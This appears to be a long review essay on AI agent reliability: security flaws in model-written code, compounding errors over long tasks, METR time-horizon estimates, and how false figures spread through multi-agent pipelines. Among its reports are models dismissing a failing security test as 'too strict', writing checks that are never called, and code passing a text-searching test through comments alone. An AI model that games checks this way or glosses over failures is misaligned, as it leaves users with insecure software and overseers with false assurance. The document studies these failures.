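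Wu and colleagues also had security experts read 20 failed attempts by each model, which gives some direct evidence of mistaken reasoning. Kimi-K3 tended to treat the written requirements as complete. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes reasoned that "the test is too strict" and left the problem unfixed.

In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports files in YAML, a text format for data. It used the YAML parser's default mode, which attackers can exploit because it lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of objects the program creates. Kimi-K3 tested its work thoroughly, but only against the requirements it had recognised. It compiled the code, wrote 27 checks, fixed a bug they revealed and added six more checks. The service then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe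 mode and passed every test.

### Old mistakes and machine-made ones

Human programmers have also made all the mistakes described so far. The benchmarks are unlikely to reveal other kinds, because they start from known types of weakness, and the tasks in SusVibes and those from Wu and colleagues come from flaws in real software. The benchmarks therefore can't measure how often models make mistakes that people don't.

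A call to a function that does not exist is a more typical model error, but it usually does not create a vulnerability, because the program stops with an error when it reaches the call and the developer notices. The exceptions are calls in code that the tests never run, and invented packages, whose names an outsider can register.

A check that only appears to work is more dangerous because the program still runs normally. Wu and colleagues' experts found that GLM-5.3 sometimes wrote a security check and never called it, and that some of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's validation was "in name only". Comments can also mislead. If the invoice page had the comment "only the owner can see this invoice" above code that doesn't compare owners, the comment would be a hallucination. Human programmers also leave unused checks and outdated comments in their code. None of the benchmarks here measures how often models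 do this, or whether they do it more than people.

Such text can mislead readers and also let vulnerable code pass automated tests. When Wu and colleagues examined the tests that came with many of the vulnerabilities they studied, they found that a program could sometimes pass a security test just by including certain comments, because the test searched the source text. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed.

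Models also repeat specific old flaws from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code along with its vulnerability and occasionally replaced a strict check with a lenient one. Fable 5 copied original code word for word more than any other model in the test. People copy insecure code too, but a widely used model can put the same flaw into many unrelated programs whose developers have never seen the original.

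### Do people write safer code?

SusVibes can't show whether models write safer code than people, because it leaves out all the features that people wrote securely the first time. Zhao and colleagues chose each task because the first human version was insecure. Those programmers would therefore automatically score zero on security, so a model's score of 37% does not show that it is safer than people.

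*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, summarises two older studies that offer a more direct comparison. In one, Asare and colleagues had Copilot complete code at points where programmers had once made a security mistake. It repeated the old flaw more often than it wrote the corrected version, but unlike the programmers it did not go wrong every time. This design has the same bias as SusVibes, because it only includes cases where the programmers had failed.

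Perry and colleagues avoided that bias in a 2023 user study by comparing programmers who had an AI assistant with others who did not. The assisted programmers wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. This is the fairer of the two comparisons, but it tested people using an early assistant, not today's agents working alone. The result may no longer hold, because Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models found that more capable models write more secure code. No comparably fair test has settled whether current agents write less secure code than programmers working without them.

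### When the flaws reach users

Insecure generated code has reached public projects. Kadam's review cites work by Fu and colleagues, who found 43 categories of weakness in AI-generated code on GitHub. Zhao and colleagues mention reports of access keys exposed in plain text and faulty login systems, some of which attackers had already exploited. Their brief account, drawn from an article by the software company Databricks, doesn't identify the applications or establish whether anyone reviewed the code, so it can't show whether the model's error or a lack of review was decisive.

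How easily a reviewer can catch a security flaw in generated code probably depends on the flaw. A scanner or a quick reading should catch an access key in plain text, so if one reaches release, the main failure would be a lack of review. A missing ownership check is harder to see because no single line is wrong. On an invoice page, for example, a reviewer would have to know that suppliers must not see each other's invoices, and think to test the page with two accounts.

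### Finding and repairing flaws

Models can also do this review, and they may remove flaws that people left behind. Ong and Vikati point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in decades-old code. Even a model that writes insecure code can help another model's user, because different models miss different flaws. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six agents wrote secure working code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best single agent. That is a reason to have a second model review the first one's code, although writing secure code is a different task from finding flaws in existing code.

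Models have had mixed results in tests of finding flaws in code. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* found that models with nearly perfect scores at writing code still struggled to find and fix subtle bugs, though the models it cites as capable, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer current. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* combines the share of real flaws a model finds and the share of its reports that are correct into one score. GPT-5.6 Sol led the initial results with 35.58. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents must find and repair flaws hidden in real projects without being given a diagnosis. None of the eleven agents tested was best across all languages and types of weakness.

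Vercel argues that defenders have an advantage over attackers because they know their own code. That advantage helps little if someone accepts an agent's program without review by a person or another model. For those who do review the code, cost may become the obstacle. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates that human review of Fable 5.1's run on the Endor Labs benchmark would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 to generate the code. Fewer than half of the solutions were secure, and nobody could tell which ones without reading them all.

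## How do small error rates add up over a long task?

An agent that adds a feature to a program or closes a company's monthly accounts may take hundreds of steps, many of which rely on earlier ones. An error rate that seems negligible for a single step can make the whole task more likely to fail than succeed.

### The compounding formula

In the simplest model, each step is right with the same probability p, no step affects the chances of another, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. Two steps are both right with probability p × p, and n steps are all right with probability

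P(success) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If p is the success rate per step, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half when n = ln ½ / ln p. For small error rates, this length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success.

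| Each step right | Success over 100 steps | Length at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

The title of the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, refers to this arithmetic. On a single-step benchmark, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks like stagnation because it is less than one percentage point. On a long task, the same improvement raises the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no errors from about 69 to 693.

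The formula applies only when one wrong step ruins the whole task. If the accounts agent handles 100 unrelated invoices and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will get about one wrong on average, and 37% is the chance that it gets all 100 right. The research organisation METR makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one 1,000-hour task.

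### From imitation learning to language models

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell described a worse form of compounding. In imitation learning, a program learns by copying an expert's actions. A driving program might learn from recordings of a careful driver, which nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane. If the program steers too far to the side even once, it faces a view the recordings never showed, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

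Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would meet, and that after its first error it gets every later step wrong. The first error falls on any given step with probability at most ε. At step 1 of a task with T steps it would spoil all T of them, at step 2 it would spoil T − 1, and so on, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

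When an error can spoil the steps that follow it, the expected number of bad steps can grow with the square of the task's length. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, that means up to about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task and up to about 20 in a 200-step task. If each error spoiled only its own step, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy. They let the program act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and trained the program on the answers. Under suitable conditions, the expected number of errors then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The quadratic growth came from the program never having learned to recover from its mistakes, not from acting one step at a time.

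Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the compounding formula to language models in talks in 2023. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time were "doomed" and could not be fixed without a major redesign.

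Long reasoning traces are hard to reconcile with this argument. Even if only one token in 10,000 were fatal, a trace of 50,000 tokens would end in a correct answer less than 1% of the time, yet reasoning models often write long traces and get the answer right. Either fatal tokens are extremely rare, or a wrong token is usually not fatal because the model can notice and correct the mistake. Some evidence supported LeCun in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to defend a wrong first answer instead of correcting it. The argument therefore depends on how often models recover from mistakes.

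### What recovery changes

A model with two states shows how much recovery matters. Call the agent's situation correct if the files, records and notes it relies on are right, and wrong otherwise. In each step, a correct situation goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong one gets repaired with probability r. If cₜ is the probability that the situation is correct after t steps, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)cₜ + r(1 − cₜ).

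In the long run, errors and repairs balance. That happens when e·c = r(1 − c), which gives

c = r/(e + r).

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 10%, the situation is correct about 91% of the time, however long the task. With a recovery rate of only 1%, it is correct half the time. If r is zero, cₜ equals (1 − e)ᵗ, which is LeCun's formula. An agent can therefore be fairly reliable over a long task without catching most errors immediately, as long as its recovery rate is much higher than its error rate.

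This result no longer holds if the agent can take irreversible actions. Somebody can correct the wrong account number in Norwell Paper's record before the payment goes out, but correcting it afterward doesn't bring the money back. Suppose that at each step taken while an error remains uncorrected, the agent has a 1% chance of doing something it cannot undo. With the same error and recovery rates as before, the chance that this has happened is about 7% after 100 steps and 57% after 1,000. Recovery slows the increase, but the chance still approaches 100% as the task gets longer.

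The recovery rate also differs greatly between errors. An unregistered package name produces an error message, but a missing permission check or a wrong account number in the right format does not. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work on long tasks, cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, such as a test result. The survey also finds that the software that runs the model's tools and handles retries often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does.

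People still do some of the recovery. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. A success rate that includes those tasks accurately reflects what a person and an agent can do together, but it greatly overstates what the agent would do unattended.

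### When one error makes the next more likely

The compounding formula also requires errors at different steps to be independent, but real errors often share a cause. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. It gets every step right on the easy tasks and 98% of steps right on the hard ones, for an average of 99%. Over 100 steps, it completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is 57%. That is higher than the formula's 37% because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks.

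Errors can also cause further errors, which pushes the success rate below the formula's prediction. Sinha and colleagues studied this with a task that tested only execution. They listed a number for each of a set of common words in the prompt, so the model needed no outside knowledge, and told it which words to look up in each turn, so it needed no planning. The model only had to find the numbers, add them to a running total and report the total.

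Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the main group of open models, was getting the right total less than half the time. Its accuracy per step fell as the task went on, which the compounding formula does not account for.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. This effect is called self-conditioning, and it makes sense for a program trained to continue text. Larger models handled long text better but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

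When Qwen3 models wrote a reasoning trace before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations, and that removing old traces from the text the models read may reduce the influence of earlier turns. Reasoning also let models execute many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 executed more than 1,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet executed 432.

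The experiment is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers planted the earlier errors themselves. The reassuring finding about reasoning is harder to generalise, because a model can recompute a sum from the numbers in its prompt but can't use the same method to check whether two suppliers are the same business.

### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It fits a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to human working time, and the agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

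Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the compounding formula could explain METR's early results. In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that hasn't failed yet. If an agent's hazard is constant for each minute of human time, its success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = (½)^(t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. T is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

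The formula also predicts how much shorter a task must be for a higher success rate. If T is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), the horizon for a success rate q is T × ln q / ln ½. That is about a third of T for 80%, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

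The human results in the same data suggested that a constant hazard rate was not the full explanation. People who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate would predict about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their earlier failures, or that averaging people of different abilities might have flattened the curve.

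Ord had offered the constant hazard as a default that evidence could overturn, and in February 2026 accepted that it had. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = (½)^((t/T)ᵏ).

The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6. The estimate for people was 0.37.

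For a fixed 50% horizon, an agent with a lower k succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on short ones. The difference is large at the high success rates a company would want before letting an agent make payments. The table gives the horizons for a hypothetical agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
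|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

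### Does the risk really fall during a task?

A hazard curve can fall like this because the tasks vary in difficulty, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose an agent always completes half of all tasks, while on the other half its chance of success halves with each hour of length. It then succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and 56% of three-hour tasks. The second hour removes 17% of the remaining successes and the third only 10%. The hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant within each group, because a growing share of the successes at greater lengths comes from the easy tasks.

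Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that even a perfectly measured log-logistic or Weibull curve can't rule out a hazard that rises within every task. In a 2025 footnote, Ord had already mentioned the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks.

METR's tasks do seem to be a mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An analysis that Zhao cites found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% predicted if the runs were independent. A success rate of 50% is therefore little help in predicting the result on any particular task, and repeating a failed task, or taking a vote among several attempts, would often produce the same failure.

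Repeated runs can also help distinguish the explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally demanding two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. If the long run succeeds less often than that, the hazard rises during a task.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, comparing only runs from different batches. The hazard appeared to rise for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data release, and for three of the five models in the newer release that allowed the comparison. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing, this result disappeared for all ten of the strongest models in the newer release. The hazard may rise or stay constant, and the data give no good reason to think it falls.

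### Rates in 2026

In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the roughly five hours of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Intervals are this wide because the best agents now complete most of the test suite, leaving few long tasks to separate them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current version take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

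When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure, so there is no precise current horizon for the strongest models.

Time horizon estimates are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that task difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes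 of human time, then rises steadily. This conflicts with the half-life formula, which assumes that every minute of human time carries the same risk of failure.

Companies' own records offer a check on these benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how the company's coding agents perform on its researchers' work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help. The last row of the table squares the rates for the shorter tasks to show what a constant hazard would predict for tasks twice as long.

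| Human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4–8 hours, as predicted by a constant hazard | 5% | 21% |

In both months, agents did much better on the longer tasks than simple compounding predicts. A likely reason is that the tasks varied in difficulty, since agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users. Agents could also have done better by recovering from errors during a task. An agent that fails more than half of its half-day tasks therefore doesn't necessarily fail because of their length.

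Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside companies is far harder for agents than METR's benchmark suggests. Naam compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with an estimate that extrapolates METR horizons from a general index of AI capability. For September 2026, the estimate puts the horizon at 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

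METR would agree with part of this, since it reports that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. The size of the gap is less certain, because it is extrapolated rather than measured and because impossible tasks make an 80% threshold harder to reach. If a sixth of the requests in a company's records were impossible, an agent would have to complete 96% of the others to reach 80%. Naam's comparison is still a good reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon will hold for office work.

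### The same steps in a longer task

A pass-or-fail result at the end of a run can't show where the run went wrong. Chen and colleagues find that such results become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers increasingly record what happens at each step instead. They consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

All the curves above assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this by recording individual steps as Qwen3-8B, a small open model with reasoning switched on, worked through 100 chains of small calculations. Each step multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Each chain had a 24-step version, which was identical to the first 24 steps of its 48-step version. Zhao ran each chain eight times at each length.

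The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three further experiments also found a drop. In one of them, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed on steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

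The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause Zhao identified, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. A fixed error rate per step can't describe this behaviour, because the rate depends on how much work the model is given. Zhao tested two small models on one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for a current agent that reads files and runs programs.

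When Zhao split the task and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new one, starting from the correct result of step 24, the failure rate fell to about that of a short task. The improvement could have come from the shorter lists or from the absence of the model's earlier reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, splitting a task like this requires somebody to know the correct intermediate value. If an accounts agent began the second half of its work from a wrong balance, it would no longer have the earlier entries that might have revealed the mistake.

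## What happens to a false statement as it passes from one agent to the next?

An agent that does a whole task itself can usually go back to the files it started from. When one agent hands work to another, the second often receives only a piece of text, such as a summary or a list of figures. If that text contains a false statement, the second agent may build on it, drop it or correct it, depending largely on whether it has anything to compare the statement with.

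### Pipelines before language models

Engineers knew this problem long before they had agents. Language-processing software used to run as a chain of programs, each of which passed on only its best guess. One labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, another used the labels to work out the grammar of the sentence, and a third used the grammar to decide who did what to whom.

In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006), Finkel, Manning and Ng argued that errors spread and compound when each program in a chain passes only its best answer to the next, because that answer doesn't show whether another label was almost as likely. They had each program draw many samples from its range of possible answers, ran the rest of the chain on each sample, and combined the results. This improved performance on both tasks they tried. A chain of agents can lose the same information about uncertainty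 if each agent passes on only one text.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described how learned systems can come to depend on each other. If a team trains a second model to correct the first one's output, the second comes to depend on the first one's particular mistakes, so improving the first can make the whole system worse. They also warned of "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's output from a file or log without the knowledge of the model's owners, who therefore don't know whom to tell when the output is wrong.

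### A false figure in a four-agent pipeline

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false figures through a pipeline of four language-model agents. A researcher agent takes figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a narrative of 300–500 words, and a reviewer checks that the narrative is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings, and each later agent sees just the text from the one before it.

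In one example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the text. Checking the 8.3% now requires finding the figures for both years and redoing the calculation. The remark about supply chains contains no number to check.

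The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, which are about real company filings and have known answers. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. (The Boeing figure is only 12.8% too high, so it is an illustration, not a typical case from the experiment.) The researchers then checked each agent's output in two ways. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, looked for suspicious claims without seeing the true figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with the true ones.

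| Output checked | Detected by the model judge | Detected by comparison with true figures | Detected by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst turned figures into calculations and the writer turned calculations into prose. The reviewer made little difference. In the final text, both checks missed 23.7% of the altered figures.

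Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline hides errors, but some of those errors may no longer be in the text. A short narrative can't include every figure, and no check can find one that the writer left out. In a later run of the experiment with a different model, 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final report even though nobody had checked anything. But a conclusion can stay in the report after the figure behind it is dropped. If the writer leaves out the $71.2 billion but keeps the cost headwinds, a program that compares numbers finds nothing wrong. The paper also doesn't report how often the judge flagged correct figures, so part of the judge's 72% may come from flagging many figures, right or wrong.

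Better judges helped but still missed some errors. When five models examined the researcher's output, the best, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0% of the altered figures and the worst, Llama 3 70B, detected 51.4%. Altered dollar amounts were harder to detect than altered percentages, because a judge without the filing can assess only whether a figure is plausible, and a cost that is 15% too high is still plausible for a large company.

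### Checks between the agents

Singh and Pawar then ran the pipeline in three versions, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks. In the second, a program compared the finished report with the true figures. In the third, the program made the same comparison after each of the first three agents and gave the next agent the corrections to make. Such a check between two steps is called a verification gate.

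| | No checks | Final check only | Gates between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Altered figures replaced by the right value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked, but this comparison can't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. The final check could find errors but not correct them, since no agent came after it. Its pipeline was otherwise the same as the one without checks, so the 2.3-point difference between them is presumably chance. A fair test of timing would let the final check send the report back with the same corrections that the gates supplied.

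The quality scores have a similar problem. Singh and Pawar treat the drop from 4.44 to 3.93 as an effect of the gates. But reports that went through the final check scored 0.28 higher than reports without checks, even though the final check changed nothing in them. Chance could therefore account for a good part of the drop. The gates probably caused some of it, because in 87 of the 266 cases they caught, the wrong figure was removed without being replaced by the right one, which left a gap in the report.

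The gates also had access to the true figures. A company that already had those figures would have little need for an agent to extract them. A practical gate would have to look up each figure in the filing, and it could make mistakes in doing so. The experiment also tested only large, planted errors. Singh and Pawar expect gates to do worse on errors below 5%, partly because their gates ignore differences of up to 2%.

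### Can the gate rates predict survival?

The paper offers a formula for pipelines of any length. If a false statement escapes gate k with probability sₖ, then its chance of surviving the whole pipeline is

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁,

where n is the number of agents. The three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, so the paper takes 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% as the escape probabilities. Their product is 10.6%, while the measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding and to figures that agents had rewritten in another format, which the gates then missed.

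A more basic problem is that the product is valid only if s₂ is the chance of escaping the second gate for a figure that has already escaped the first. The published rates are shares of all 346 figures, and the gates mostly caught the same ones. The first gate alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught 76.9%, so the last two found only about five of the roughly 85 figures that the first had missed. The remaining 23.1% escaped every gate, more than twice the share the formula gives. A smaller share reached the final report because the agents dropped some figures that no gate had caught.

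The 89.3% is also misleading because only 24.6% of the altered figures were still in the text when the third gate ran, so the gate could hardly have caught many more. It is therefore weak support for Singh and Pawar's view that errors are almost unrecoverable once a writer has put them into prose. The last column below divides each gate's catch by the number of altered figures still in the text, assuming that the gates caught only those figures.

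| Gate placed after | Caught, out of all altered figures | Altered figures still in the text | Caught, out of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

Prose seems to make errors harder to catch, but by much less than the paper suggests. Some of the decline may also have occurred because most of the easy figures were already gone.

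Singh and Pawar advise anyone with limited resources to install the first gate before the others because it caught the most, but they never ran the pipeline with that gate alone. About half of all the altered figures were still in the analyst's text after the first gate had caught them, so the analyst often kept, or at least repeated, a figure it had been told to correct. Most of these figures disappeared only after the second gate had run. The second gate may therefore have mattered because it repeated corrections, even though it found few new errors.

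### When later agents correct errors

About a quarter of the altered figures reverted to the correct value even without any checks. The paper doesn't explain how. The correct figure may also have appeared elsewhere in the researcher's text, or the model may have reproduced it from its training data.

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found much more correction of this kind. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split every answer into single claims and used a list of reference facts and a model as judge to score each claim from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant worse hallucination. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent's answer to 0.272 for the last agent's.

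They also matched the claims in each answer with those in the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of the claims and weakened another 19.4%. It left a hallucination unchanged in 21.3% of cases and made it worse in 7.3%. It deleted most of the remaining claims.

The later agents in the two experiments had different information to check claims against. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The topics were also common in the training data of any large model, so an agent could compare a claim about photosynthesis with what it had learned. Singh and Pawar's writer had no such help with a company's costs. An agent that receives the wrong account number for Norwell Paper is in the same position as the writer, because it can't work out the right number from general knowledge.

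The improvement may be due as much to the choice of models as to correction. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for all first agents, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for all third agents. It appears that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third, and Llama may simply write answers that score better. A further test with the models in different orders helps separate these explanations. The final score was 0.263–0.271 with Llama last and 0.326–0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 had scored 0.418 when it went first, so it did better when it could see other answers, which suggests that some of the correction was real.

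Accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly over the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, even though the hallucination score also fell. That score counts a claim as unsupported if nothing in the reference list resembles it, so an agent can improve the score by removing details, including true ones. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. They also planned to test planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, which would have allowed a closer comparison with Singh and Pawar, but the paper gives no results for these tests.

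Stronger models may not correct each other more. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost nothing, while small ones stayed more independent. It suggests that capable models give more persuasive reasons, so the others are more likely to defer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting questions on which agents failed to correct mistakes even though no error had been planted. On one, agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. On the other, a sequential pipeline gave a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

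### Tracing an error to its source

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) studies a single agent that works in five stages: interpreting a question, retrieving documents, reasoning about them, using tools and writing an answer. It defines a cascading hallucination as an error that persists or grows as later stages build on it. This definition excludes errors that a later stage corrects, so the study can't show how often correction happens.

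Mishra's system, CHARM, runs alongside the agent. It compares each stage's output with the retrieved documents, measures how far the meaning has drifted between stages, and checks whether confidence has risen without new evidence. Unlike Singh and Pawar's gates, it doesn't need the right answer in advance. Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs by swapping in false documents, adding misleading hints or deleting words such as "possibly". CHARM caught 89.4% of the errors and raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. Checking only the final answer caught 24.3%. Asking the agent to review its own answer caught 12.8% and raised false alarms on 14.5% of clean runs, so this method flagged clean runs slightly more often than flawed ones.

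The 89.4% and the 24.3% don't measure the same thing. CHARM got credit only if it raised the alarm no more than one stage after the planted error, a standard that a check of the final answer can't meet for early errors. If any alarm before the final stage counts, CHARM caught every planted error, which suggests that planted errors are easy to detect. It did less well on natural errors, flagging 38 of 50 runs that had gone wrong on their own.

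Those 50 runs are also the best evidence here of how errors spread when nobody plants them. Manual inspection found that in 34 of them, an early error had led to later steps that were reasonable in themselves but wrong. In 12, the error arose only when the agent wrote its final answer, so no gate between earlier steps could have caught it. The sample is small and includes only runs with wrong answers, so it leaves out every early error that the agent corrected.

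*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can find the source of an error afterwards. Of the 693 runs it collected from seven agent systems, 443 ended in a plausible but wrong answer. For each run, human annotators identified the step responsible, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. Their first judgements agreed about 78% of the time.

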